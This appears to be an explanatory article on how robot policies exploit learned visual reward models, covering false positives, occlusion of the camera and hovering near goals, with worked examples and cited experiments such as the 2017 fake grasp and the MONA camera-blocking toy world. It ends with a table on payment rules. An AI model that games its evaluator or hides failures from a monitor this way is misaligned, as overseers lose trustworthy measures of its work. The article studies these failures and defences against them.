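# How robot policies exploit learned visual reward models, and what defends against it

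## How is a robot rewarded by what a camera sees?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. Roboticists call the program a *policy*: it takes in the robot's observations, usually camera images and joint positions, and puts out the next movement. One recorded attempt at a task is a *rollout*. A number, the *reward*, rates the attempt, either after every step or once at the end, and the training algorithm changes the policy so that movements followed by high reward become more frequent. In the standard notation, which Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, also use, training looks for the policy π with the largest

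J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number below 1 that makes later reward count for less, and E is the average over the rollouts that π produces. The formula represents the task only through the rewards, so training pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour is rewarded.

A simulator stores the position of every object, so a few lines of code can compute a *ground-truth reward*, for example by checking whether a can lies inside a bin. A physical robot has no such record. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists the equipment that earlier projects installed to get one: thermal cameras to follow a liquid, motion-capture sensors to follow objects, and accelerometers to register the state of a door. A new task needs different equipment. Some projects use a rule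 of thumb instead, such as tracking coloured pixels in one part of the image, which *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) cites as an example of a fragile rule. A person could label every outcome, but a typical training run involves tens or even hundreds of thousands of states, according to Singh and colleagues.

Most robots already have a camera, though. A *visual reward model* is a learned model that scores a rollout from camera images, usually together with a written instruction. It is also cheap to run. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 0.26 seconds per rollout on a single H100 processor, or about 19 US cents per thousand rollouts before the costs of processing the video and serving the model.

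### Four kinds of visual reward model

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 "verifiers" for robot policies and groups them by the source of the judgment: a person, a formal rule, a learned model, or the policy's own internals. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 learned verifiers by what they output, such as whether the task is done, how far along it is, or which of two attempts is better. Four designs are enough to show how these verifiers produce their scores.

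Suppose a robot arm is told to "put the can in the bin". It reaches for the can, lifts it, carries it over the bin and holds it there until time runs out, so the can never goes in. The scores below are invented to show what each kind of output looks like for this rollout.

| Source of the reward | Arm reaches for the can | Can lifted | Can held over the bin, time up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground truth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
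| Goal classifier, log-probability | −4.6 (p = 0.01) | −2.3 (p = 0.10) | −0.2 (p = 0.80) |
| VLM asked once, at the end | none yet | none yet | "yes" = 1 |
| Progress model | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Image–text similarity | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

For a *goal classifier*, the user collects images of the finished task and images of other states, and a neural network learns from them to output the probability p that an image shows success. The reward is log p. Singh and colleagues note that log p often climbs smoothly as the robot nears the goal, which guides the policy before its first success. Going from p = 0.01 to 0.10 raises the reward as much as going from 0.10 to 1. The theory comes from *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which treats success as an event and the reward as the log-probability that it occurs. The user chooses whether the event should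 happen at every step, at one set time, or at least once. Under the every-step version, the hovering arm in the table receives −0.2 at each step it stays put, while an arm still on its way receives −2 or −5.

A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text or scores, so one can ask it whether the task is done. Models that answer only this question are called *success detectors*. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) puts each task into the template "Did the robot successfully {task}?" and pairs the question with a single image or a short clip. Chen's RoboJev takes the instruction, ten frames and the final frames from any other cameras, and returns a probability of success. Gumbsch and colleagues query their model once per rollout to save computation, so a single wrong "yes" rewards the whole attempt. They found that VLMs often report success in pick-and-place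 tasks while the robot is still picking the object up, so the can example is realistic.

*Progress models* estimate how far the task has advanced. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents one that takes video frames and an instruction and returns a progress value between 0 and 1 and a success prediction for every frame. Given two videos, it also predicts which one does the task better. Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward to give the finished rollout a single grade from 1 to 5. A general-purpose VLM can also estimate progress from a prompt. One prompt in *D&A* (2026) asks for a percentage at each frame, points out that the robot can reverse its progress, and tells the model to consider whether the task is really complete before it responds.

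Policies can learn better from the finer scale. Lee and colleagues trained policies on three simulated tasks with different learned rewards, and the progress rewards worked nearly as well as the ground truth, while a learned yes-or-no reward did significantly worse. The drawback is that a progress model is supposed to give the hovering arm in the table a fairly high score, and the policy receives that score whether or not the arm ever lets go.

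*Image–text similarity* needs no robot training. A network such as CLIP converts the image and the instruction into two lists of numbers, and the reward measures how well they align. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this reward as a semantic prior rather than a calibrated measure of progress, and note that it often needs rescaling or a threshold to be usable. The can and the bin are in view from the first frame to the last, so the score may barely change. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports that such models gave high rewards even to manipulated pairings of trajectory and instruction.

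### Why training finds the errors that pay

A *false positive* is a failed rollout or state that the reward model scores as a success. A *false negative* is a success that it scores as a failure. Both are common. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes recognised and the share of failures recognised, so guessing gives 0.50. Some detectors err almost entirely in one direction. On one source, RoboFAC-7B, a model built to detect robot failures, labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

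RoboFAC-7B would be nearly useless as a reward, but also nearly impossible to exploit. When a success gets no reward (a false negative), the policy drifts away from it, and learning slows or stops. Training never steers the policy towards false negatives, because they bring no reward, but it does steer the policy back to false positives, which are rewarded. Singh and colleagues point out that the policy is trained to reach states with high predicted success, so the states it exploits must be among those the classifier wrongly accepts.

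High accuracy does little to stop a policy from exploiting the detector. Suppose a starting policy succeeds in 5 of 100 rollouts, and the detector accepts those 5 along with 5 of the 95 failures. The detector is right about 95 of the 100 rollouts, but half of the rollouts it rewards are failures, and the training algorithm can't distinguish them from the successes. If hovering over the bin is easier to repeat than a clean release, the policy will learn to hover.

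Gumbsch and colleagues build this asymmetry into their method, which searches for a better way to word the question the VLM is asked. They score each wording by the share of failures the VLM rejects plus one hundredth of the share of successes it recognises. Because successes count for so little, the search sometimes reaches a wording that makes the VLM answer "no" to everything. It rarely recovers from this, so they run it several times from different starting points.

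False positives can harm learning even when the policy doesn't exploit them. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* tested simulated reward models with built-in false positives on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Completing every sub-task still earned the maximum total reward, so in theory the policy should have eventually converged. The paper concluded that in practice such errors can drastically lengthen learning or prevent convergence. When a policy fails under a faulty reward, researchers therefore need to check whether it learned to exploit the errors or just learned nothing from a noisy signal.

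The more strongly a reward model's score is optimised, the more accurate the model needs to be. In their survey, Liang and colleagues point out that choosing among finished rollouts only requires the model to rank them correctly, whereas training a policy on the score pushes the policy towards executions in which motion, elapsed time or appearance no longer reflect the true state of the task.

### What one image leaves out

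Better training cannot fix some of a reward model's errors, because the image does not contain the information needed to judge success. Gumbsch and colleagues model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the true state s is hidden and the robot receives only an observation o. Success depends on s, but the reward model computes its score from o.

Suppose a robot is rewarded for putting a can in an opaque bin, and a side camera records the same image whether the can is in the bin or on the table behind it. The true reward is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, but a reward model that sees only that image must score both the same. It will either count the can on the table as a success (a false positive) or the can in the bin as a failure (a false negative). More training images from the same camera can't fix this. The model needs another view, earlier frames,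 or a different sensor.

Earlier frames matter because, as Zhang and colleagues stress, similar-looking states can mean different things depending on what happened before. A closed drawer looks the same whether or not the robot has just put a spoon in it.

Real footage contains many misleading views. In one FailBench rollout, a robot had to put food in a box, but its gripper never closed. From one camera, the grapes appear to be between the jaws, but two others clearly show them still on the table. The VLM Gemma-4-31B-it received all three views and still answered "success", so a missing view cannot fully explain the error. Navasardyan and colleagues read a number of the model's reasoning traces and found that it tended to identify the doubtful point and then resolve it in favour of success. They followed no fixed protocol and claim no statistical support for this finding, but a policy could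 exploit such a tendency.

Current models also lack a good way to abstain. The survey by Liang and colleagues includes a test on 1,117 videos of real robots, in which over a third of the single camera views gave only partial or insufficient evidence about the task. None of the 27 evaluators they ran, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had an output for "cannot tell". When no view showed the task at all, most of the evaluators that compare two frames at a time still reported progress.

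### When an error becomes exploitation

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, give a definition for reinforcement learning in general, with no cameras involved. Write J_learned(π) for the expected reward that the policy receives in training and J_true(π) for the expected reward its designers intended. An update from π to π′ is *reward hacking* if

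J_learned(π′) > J_learned(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

Suppose a detector accepts a can that hovers above the bin as well as one that ends up in it. At first, the can ends up in the bin in 20% of rollouts and hovers above it in 10%. After some training, it ends up in the bin in 10% and hovers above it in 60%. The average learned reward has risen from 0.3 to 0.7, while the average true reward has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1.

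The definition misses two important cases. In one experiment, Gumbsch and colleagues trained a policy using only a VLM's judgments as reward, in a simulated task where the robot must fit a nut in place. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose but the policy never completed the task. True reward started at zero, so it could not fall. In the second case, *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on Robometer's reward to open a particular drawer, and both task success and openings of the wrong drawer rose by about ten percentage points. Because true reward rose, the definition doesn't cover this case, and an engineer watching the success rate wouldn't notice the problem either.

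A wider definition, which covers all of these, is that *exploitation* occurs when training makes a behaviour more frequent because the reward model overrates it. It is hard to show that the overrating caused the increase, and the available evidence supports that causal claim to three different degrees.

The weakest evidence is an error on a fixed video, which is what FailBench and the test by Liang and colleagues provide. Such an error shows that a false positive exists, but not whether any policy would find it. These tests are still informative. Lee and colleagues compared reward models of varying accuracy on their simulated tasks and found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy on held-out rollouts and the performance of the policies trained on them. However, they measured overall task performance, and the drawer result shows that overall success can improve while one particular failure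 becomes more common.

The next kind of error is found during training, by comparing the learned reward with the true reward while the policy learns from the reward model. In the nut experiment, the policy received increasing reward for failures as training went on. The gap between the learned and true reward curves alone doesn't show whether the same algorithm would have solved the task with a correct reward or was too weak to solve it.

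The strongest evidence is a failure that becomes more common with training on the learned reward but not with otherwise identical training on a ground-truth reward. Luo and colleagues ran this control in every comparison, using the simulator's own record of task completion as the reward and keeping the initial policy, optimiser and training budget the same. In the drawer task, training on the ground-truth reward raised only the success rate, so the learned reward explains the extra wrong-drawer openings.

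A control like this requires access to the true state, which Zhang and colleagues consider practical mainly in simulation or in scenes fitted with sensors. The best evidence about visual reward models therefore tends to come from settings where they are least needed, because the reward can be computed from the true state. Luo and colleagues tested their drawer policies on a physical arm, but trained them in the simulator.

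## Which policies fooled a camera by occlusion or viewpoint?

The best-known robot that exploited a camera's viewpoint appears in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). It was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. The source describes the case in two sentences, and the robot's developers published no control experiment or numbers for it.

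### The human judges made the first mistake

The robot came out of a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, which trained policies on human judgments instead of a programmed reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe three processes that run side by side:

1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to earn more reward from a neural network, the *reward predictor*.
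2. The software picks pairs of clips of this behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls a tie, or marks the pair as impossible to compare.
3. The reward predictor learns to reproduce these choices.

The predictor scores every step of a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of two clips, the method assumes that a person prefers clip 1 with probability

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

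Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Suppose the judges can't tell a real grasp from a hand in front of the object, and pick each one half the time. The best fit is R₁ = R₂, so the fake grasp gets the same reward as the real one. Suppose they also prefer the fake grasp to a hand resting beside the object in nine comparisons out of ten. The fit then scores the fake grasp ln 9 ≈ 2.2 higher than the resting hand. The policy can therefore collect the full reward for grasping without grasping anything. This example ignores the random answers that Christiano and colleagues also allow for.

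So the trick fooled the human judges first, and the reward predictor learned the mistake from their labels. The predictor may not have received images. According to the appendix of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the predictor for simulated robots was a small two-layer network, and only the one for Atari video games took images as input. OpenAI doesn't say which kind the grasping robot had. If its inputs included the positions of the hand and the object, the predictor had enough information to detect the fake grasp but learned to reward it because the judges had favored it.

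The instructions for simulated robot tasks told contractors to judge only events they had seen in the clip, and to click "can't tell" if they found it hard to evaluate. For a pendulum task, the instructions warned contractors to expect many such answers, because the pendulum could swing off the side of the screen. The training procedure discarded clip pairs marked "can't tell", so a hidden outcome did not in itself lower the reward. But this option only helps when the contractor notices that something is missing. A hand in front of an object can appear to be grasping it, and contractors answered the average query in three to five seconds.

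More human feedback would probably not have helped either, because people labeling the fake grasp from the same camera view would have repeated the mistake. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's post on the same project, describes a different failure that new labels can correct. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, the policy reached situations for which the predictor had no labels, and the predictor overrated some of them. In the video game Pong, the policy learned to hit the ball back and forth without winning or losing a point, which a person can see and label as poor play.

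OpenAI added thick white lines to the judges' view to make depth easier to estimate, and writes that this "addressed this particular problem". If the robot then learned to grasp, that would be good evidence that the ambiguous view caused the exploit, since only the judges' view had changed. However, OpenAI doesn't report success rates from before or after the fix, how many comparisons or training runs it used, or whether the policy later found another misleading pose. Christiano and colleagues' paper contains no grasping task, and DeepMind's post doesn't mention the incident. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, retells it and attributes it to the single viewpoint, but adds no measurements. The only evidence is therefore the developers' own observation and a short animation, which is enough to believe the exploit happened,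 but not to estimate how often it would happen again.

### How a 30 cm gap disappears

A single image records the direction of each point but not its distance. In the simplest model of a camera, a point X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres in front of the lens appears

u = f · X / Z

pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. Halving both X and Z leaves u unchanged, so every point along one line of sight lands on the same pixel.

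If an object is 1.0 m straight ahead of the camera and a gripper is 0.7 m ahead on the same line, both appear at the centre of the image and seem to touch, although they are 30 cm apart. Because it is nearer, the gripper can also hide an object wider than itself. A gripper 7 cm wide at 0.7 m hides an object up to 10 cm wide at 1.0 m, because 7/0.7 = 10/1.0.

One clue is the gripper's size in the image. At 0.7 m from the camera, it looks 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as large as it would at the object, 1 m away. A judge who knew the right size could notice this, but few people do, and a short clip may not provide a reference. An object in a real grasp also moves with the hand, but a judge can't check this if the policy holds the hand still.

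A second camera, also 1.0 m from the object but at a right angle to the first line of sight, would show the gripper 0.3 m to the side of the object. With a focal length of 600 pixels, the gap would be 600 × 0.3 / 1.0 = 180 pixels wide, which is easy to see in an image 640 pixels across. A smaller angle also reveals the gap. At the same distance from the object, a camera 30 degrees away from the first shows a gap of about 122 pixels, and one 10 degrees away shows about 44.

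The lines of sight from two such cameras to the object cross only at the object, so a small gripper can appear to touch it in both views only if it is actually close. A bulky arm can still block both views. A reward model may also fail to use a view that reveals the failure. In the FailBench rollout with the grapes, the model had two clear views of the failure and still output "success".

### A toy world in which blocking the camera pays

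In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a toy environment called Camera Dropbox to show an agent tampering with a camera. It is a small grid with two boxes, a hole, and a camera that watches the hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. The camera ends the episode when it detects that box. But the agent can first push a box in front of the camera. The episode then continues after the other box goes in, so the agent can push in the blocking box too and collect a second reward.

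The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. An episode of n steps is therefore worth 1 − 0.01n if the agent is honest, and one of m steps is worth 2 − 0.01m if it blocks the camera. Blocking the camera gives a higher total reward whenever it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Farquhar and colleagues computed the agent's behaviour with value iteration, which finds the best action for every state of the grid, so the algorithm was bound to find the trick if it looked far enough ahead. An appendix adds experiments with a neural network policy.

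The camera in this world only determines when the episode ends, whereas a visual reward model determines whether a box has earned a reward. The agent benefits from a false negative, which keeps the episode open for another reward, while the 2017 robot benefited from its judges' false positives. Designers who use a success detector to end episodes should therefore check how much reward the policy can still collect when the detector fails to trigger.

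Farquhar and colleagues used the toy environment to test a defence. Moving a box in front of the camera takes several steps and earns extra reward only later, so they trained an agent to consider only the immediate reward plus an overseer's rating of how useful each action would be. This agent did not block the camera, while agents that optimised over a longer horizon did. The defence would probably not have stopped the 2017 robot, because a hand already in front of the object can earn reward at every step it stays there, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot prevent exploits that are rewarded within a single step.

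### When a vision-language model mistakes occlusion for lifting

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, report something closer to the 2017 case, with VLMs in place of the human judges. They trained policies from random behaviour on 40 tasks, most in simulators and six on a physical arm, with a model's progress estimates as the only reward. When GPT-5 or one of two Gemini models supplied the reward, most failures were final policies with high estimated progress but little or no true success.

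Schroeder and colleagues watched 100 rollouts and assigned each failure one main cause. For GPT-5, they attributed 42% of failures to "perceptual hallucination of success", where the model infers success although the images contradict it. For the Gemini models, the figures were 38% and 35%. In one example, a model mistook occlusion for lifting. This mistake is easy to make because a cube disappears from its place on the table both when the gripper picks it up and when the gripper moves in front of it.

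There is no separate figure for occlusion, and the category also includes errors such as mistaking a nearby gripper for a grasp. The 100 rollouts were spread across all the reward models, so each percentage comes from a small sample.

Schroeder and colleagues also write that policies learned to place "the camera or objects" so that the model confidently reported success, but the evidence for exploitation by moving the camera is weak. A robot arm can move a camera mounted on its own wrist, but in the main experiments GPT-5 and the Gemini models received only the external view. The researchers chose that view after a comparison on ten simple simulated tasks, in which prompts with wrist images led to less success. They suggest that the gripper often blocks or dominates the wrist view. Success could have been lower because policies steered the wrist camera towards misleading views, or just because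 a poorer view made a poorer reward, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

The evidence that policies learned to hide failures is somewhat better. Schroeder and colleagues also trained their own reward model, SOLE-R1, and a weaker version that learned only from near-expert videos, some partly reversed. They kept the underlying model, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the computing budget the same. Policies trained on the weaker version exploited it much more often, and their behaviours included hovering near the target and "occluding failure". Since only the reward model's training data had changed, the reward model must have caused the overall increase in exploitation, but how much of the increase came from occlusion is unknown. The experiment also compared two learned rewards with each other, not a learned reward with the ground truth.

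### Moving cameras and image matching

A policy that controls its own camera can also learn to reveal objects, if its reward favors a clear view over a merely convincing one. *Reinforcement Learning of Active Vision for Manipulating Objects under Occlusions* (2018) tested a camera policy that received a bonus of 0.25 for every step in which a detector found the object. In one rollout, the camera moved left and up to look over an obstacle. In scenes with distractors, agents with a movable camera did better than those with a fixed one.

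Rewards that compare the current image with a picture of the goal can depend partly on where the robot's arm is, even when the goal concerns only the object. *ROLL* (2020) examines earlier methods that use a network to compress the whole image, arm included, into a list of numbers and compute the reward from that list. Keeping only the object's pixels removed the arm but worked poorly when something hid the object, so the researchers added a network with memory and trained it to cope with occlusion.

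In principle, a policy could exploit perspective here by holding the object on the right line of sight but at the wrong distance. *ROLL* shows an error in the reward, but not a policy that learned to exploit it. None of the works discussed here documents a policy that satisfied an image-matching reward through perspective or earned reward by pushing an object out of the frame.

### Rare, unreported or unmeasured?

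That leaves one famous anecdote, one toy example, and one set of modern experiments in which occlusion appears among several exploits. Two findings suggest that hiding the outcome often doesn't increase a policy's reward. In the video tests by Liang and colleagues, a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. The front camera shows every step, but the wrist camera faces the drawer front and misses the placement. Most of the evaluators scored the wrist video lower than the front video of the same success. SOLE-R1 likewise tends to give low scores when it can't determine whether the robot has grasped an object. A policy that hides the object loses reward under models like these, but gains it under a model that treats an unseen outcome as a success.

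Researchers probably also under-report these exploits. Dharna and colleagues write that accounts of such behaviour are seldom formally documented and mostly circulate as anecdotes, and 16 of the 26 in their collection had not been published before. The 2017 case likewise appeared in a company's post and not in the research paper. A team that notices an exploit and fixes it by moving the camera has little reason to publish the failed run.

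Researchers rarely measure occlusion. Luo and colleagues, whose drawer experiments have the best controls, sort rollouts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures. A gripper parked in front of the drawer handle would count as an "other failure". That category shrank by about 20 percentage points during training on Robometer's reward, so the results don't suggest that the policy increasingly hid the drawer, but they don't rule out a small increase.

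Counting blocked views after training would not be enough either, because robot arms also block the camera by accident. *Mixture of Horizons in Action Chunking* (2025) reports that the manipulator completely blocks the target from view in an open-microwave task in the RoboTwin simulator, and lists this as a difficulty of the simulator, not a learned trick. A proper test would run controlled experiments like those of Luo and colleagues and also measure how much of the target object the camera can see in each rollout, before and after training.

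## Why do visual reward models pay for unfinished tasks?

A policy can also earn reward for a plainly visible failure by stopping at a *partial state*, which is a state on the way to the goal that resembles completion, such as an object held above its target. In the nut experiment by Gumbsch and colleagues, a policy trained on simple yes-or-no verdicts earned more and more of the learned reward but never succeeded at the task.

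### Reward before the nut is on the peg

In Assemble-Nut, a simulated tabletop task from the MetaWorld collection, the robot must pick up a nut and place it onto a peg. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight VLM, supplied the reward. At every time step it received the instruction and five frames spread evenly over the rollout so far, and it returned 1 for "done" or 0 for "not done". The learning algorithm started from demonstrations. One policy imitated them, a second learned from the reward, and at each step the robot took whichever action had the higher estimated value.

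The false positives occur early. In the paper's example rollout, the VLM returned 1 before the nut was on the peg, and in pick-and-place tasks like this one it often returned 1 during the pick-up. Gumbsch and colleagues also cut three demonstrations into clips, each running from the start to some later step, and queried the VLM on every clip. It returned 1 for 5.3% of the clips in which the task was unfinished and only 0.6% of those in which it was finished.

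This reward is higher on average for unfinished stages than for the finished task, even though the VLM rejected 94.7% of unfinished clips. If these acceptance rates carried over to training, a policy that put the nut on the peg and left it there for 100 steps would expect a total reward of 0.6, while one that spent those steps at ordinary unfinished stages would expect 5.3. The exact ratio is unreliable because it comes from only three demonstrations. A policy could get a much higher total by finding a pose that the VLM accepts and staying there, because the VLM ran without random sampling and so gives identical frames the same reward.

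The learning algorithm was probably strong enough for the task. With ground-truth rewards, it peaked at roughly 60–80% success on MetaWorld tasks, although those runs rewarded the policy only at the end of each rollout. The paper doesn't describe what the trained policy did with the nut.

The errors vary widely between tasks. The same VLM accepted every finished clip of a robot placing a can in a container, but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones. It rejected every clip of the robot pulling a box with a stick. On the can task, rewording the question removed the false positives, and the VLM still recognised 68.8% of the finished clips, so the images contained enough information to distinguish most finished clips from unfinished ones.

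### A closed drawer and a toy in mid-air

Lee and colleagues found similar errors on a physical robot arm. They used Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 to grade each finished rollout from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Google DeepMind trained this model on robotics data to reason about physical scenes and estimate progress. For three rollouts that the model graded badly, the researchers then asked it to describe the video in detail.

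| Task | What the robot did | Grade | How the model's description ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pull the drawer out | Missed the handle; the drawer stayed closed | 5 | The fingers close around the handle and the arm drags the box back |
| Pull the drawer out | Opened the drawer | 2 | The gripper is in front of the handle, "appearing ready to grasp" |
| Move the toy monkey onto the towel | Held the monkey above the towel | 5 | The gripper lowers the toy, "placing the toy onto the cloth" |

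The descriptions get the scene right, including the label on a can of green beans, but they get the decisive event wrong. Lee and colleagues suggest that in the first case the model had partial evidence and filled in the rest with what usually happens in a manipulation task. The first description also doesn't justify its grade, because dragging the whole box is not the same as opening the drawer. The descriptions came from a separate prompt, so they don't show how the model arrived at its grades, but in all three cases the error in the description matches the error in the grade.

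These errors are on individual videos, but Lee and colleagues also trained policies on the model's grades. On the monkey task, success rose from 5% to 10%, which is one more success in 20 trials. The same algorithm reached 75% when a person labelled the outcomes. On the drawer task, success rose from 10% to 45% with the model's grades and to 90% with human labels. The comparison shows that the reward was at fault, but it doesn't show what the monkey policy learned, because the researchers counted only successes. The policy may have learned to hold the monkey over the towel, or it may have learned little from a noisy signal.

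### How newer models do

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 recorded rollouts. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was off by an average of 0.91 points on the five-point scale. Two newer general-purpose models were only slightly better, with average errors of 0.85 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.89 for GPT-5.2. The researchers' own RoboReward-8B had the smallest error, 0.67, but training a model specifically for robots does not guarantee good performance. In the FailBench tests by Navasardyan and colleagues, RoboReward-8B and the other purpose-built detectors all scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest.

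The most recent results are in *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 on recordings of 35 tasks, 20 of them on physical robots. One test pairs a successful rollout with a failed one of the same task and checks which gets the higher final score. The three models scored the success higher in 88–90% of pairs, so the failed rollout scored at least as high in about one pair in ten.

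The models did much worse on rollouts in which something goes wrong partway. The score should fall when the error happens, rise if the robot tries to repair it, and then keep rising if the repair works or fall if it doesn't. GPT-6.1 Sol got the whole sequence right in about a third of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in under a quarter. Several of the specialised reward models raised their scores during a repair attempt more reliably than they lowered them after it failed, so they responded more to the robot's activity than to its result.

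Liu and colleagues did not train policies on these scores, but Schroeder and colleagues trained policies on scores from GPT-5 and the Gemini models. Success reached 50% on only 7 of 40 tasks with GPT-5 and on 5 with Gemini.

### Progress labels that follow the clock

Progress models need a target value for every frame, and a video of a demonstration doesn't come with one. The cheapest substitute is time. In a successful video of T frames, frame t gets the label

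y = t / T

Schroeder and colleagues use nearly this formula, (t − 1)/(T − 1), for their videos of physical robots. *Event2Reward* (2026) measures time from the first usable frame to completion and describes the result as a numerical proxy for progress.

Suppose that in a 100-frame demonstration, the can arrives over the bin at frame 80, the gripper opens at frame 90, and the arm withdraws until frame 100. The last frame before the gripper opens is labelled 0.89, and the next is labelled 0.90. Releasing the can decides whether the task succeeds, yet it changes the label by 0.01, the same as any other frame of movement. A model that cannot distinguish a held can from a released one minimises its squared error by predicting the average label, 0.90, for frames 80 to 100. The model looks accurate because these predictions are never off by more than 0.10, but a policy that holds the can over the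 bin until time runs out will get a reward of 0.90 for every frame it spends there.

Successful demonstrations can't correct a model that rewards unfinished tasks, because in them a can held over a bin always drops in a moment later. Some developers add clips played backwards, in which the progress labels fall. These teach the model that a robot can undo its progress, but they don't show an arm hovering without making or undoing any. This may be why policies could exploit the weaker version of SOLE-R1 by hovering near the target, since that version was trained on reversed clips but no real failures.

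Liu and colleagues test whether a model tracks elapsed time instead of the task by playing a successful video forwards and then backwards as one clip. They measure how well the model's scores rise in the first half and fall in the second. A model that only counted frames would get a perfect 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, averaging 0. TOPReward-32B scored 0.94 on ordinary forward videos but averaged only 0.25 on the combined clips, so its scores must have tended to rise while the robot appeared to undo the task. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.96 with a prompt that told it to lower its estimate when progress was lost.

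TOPReward complicates this explanation because it involves no training on time-based labels. It takes its score from the probability that an off-the-shelf VLM assigns to a response that the task is complete. The researchers had also removed the written timestamps from its input. A VLM can therefore learn to associate later frames with more progress without ever seeing a t/T label. Time-based labels probably strengthen this association, but no experiment here compares policies trained with reward models that differ only in their labels.

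A related error appears in tasks with several similar steps. A single frame doesn't show which steps came before, so a progress model can mistake an early step for a later one. *ProgressCompass* (2026) calls this "phase drift". In one example, the robot has completed only the first insertion, but the model gives the progress estimate expected after the second. Supplying the missing context from an oracle cut the error of five progress models by about four fifths, while context based on the models' own outputs helped much less.

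In a simulator, the labels can come from the true state. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this, and leaves some failed clips unlabelled instead of inventing a progress curve for them. But true positions don't guarantee good labels. For simulated videos, Schroeder and colleagues combine the distance between gripper and object with the distance between object and goal, and smaller distances mean more progress. Taken literally, this formula gives a higher score to an object held at its goal than to one released there, because the distance between gripper and object grows when the arm withdraws. A task-specific weight can reduce or remove this problem.

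Labels for whole rollouts can have the same gap. Lee and colleagues used a VLM to check their training labels, and their instructions to it list "holding/releasing the gripper at the end" among requirements that can be minor. A rollout that misses one minor requirement gets 4 out of 5. A policy trained on such grades has little to gain from releasing the gripper, though the same grades may be reasonable for demonstrations.

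### Missing frames and tiny gaps

Five evenly spaced frames from a 100-step rollout are about 25 steps apart. A gripper can touch a handle, slip off and move away between two of them. Schroeder and colleagues found that the main error was a missed contact or state change, such as a latch releasing or a button going down, in 14% of the GPT-5 failures they reviewed, 17–19% of the Gemini failures and 34% of SOLE-R1's.

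A false positive arises when a reward model counts an unseen event as having happened, as Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 apparently did with the closed drawer. A missed contact alone doesn't cause one. With SOLE-R1, it usually left the progress estimate flat, so the policy got no credit for real progress.

Giving the detector more frames doesn't reliably fix the problem. Gumbsch and colleagues compared their five-frame detector with versions that received the full video or only the last frame, and both alternatives led to worse policies on the two tasks they tried. They suspect that longer inputs make the question harder for the VLM. Using a VLM four times as large didn't help substantially either. Missing frames also can't explain the monkey error, because the final frame shows the toy above the towel.

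The size of a change in the image may matter more there. VLMs divide an image into patches and convert them into *visual tokens*, the units that the language model processes. Tu and colleagues use a reward model based on Qwen3-VL, which converts a 256 × 256 pixel image into an 8 × 8 grid of tokens. If the image shows a scene one metre wide, each token covers a 12.5 cm square, and a 2 cm gap between toy and towel is about 5 pixels high. A token is a long list of numbers and can in principle encode such a gap, but the gap changes very few pixels, while carrying the toy across the table changes a large part of the image.

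A reward model can then rely on the more visible cue, even when the task is unfinished. Schroeder and colleagues attribute 18–21% of the GPT-5 and Gemini failures to appearances that usually accompany success, such as a gripper near a handle it hasn't pulled. It is unclear whether sharper images would help. Gumbsch and colleagues gave their VLM images 224 pixels across, compared with 84 for the policy, but didn't measure the effect.

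### When the policy gets paid

The same scores can produce different behaviour depending on how they turn into reward. Suppose a rollout can last 100 steps and the can is over the bin at step 20. One policy holds it there until time runs out. Another lets go, and the can is in the bin from step 26. The progress model gives 0.85 to the held can and, unless the table says otherwise, 1 to the can in the bin. These are the total rewards after step 20, without discounting:

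| Payment rule | Holds the can | Drops it in the bin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress at every step; true success ends the rollout | 80 × 0.85 = 68 | 5 × 0.85 + 1 = 5.25 |
| Progress at every step; all rollouts last 100 steps | 80 × 0.85 = 68 | 5 × 0.85 + 75 × 1 = 79.25 |
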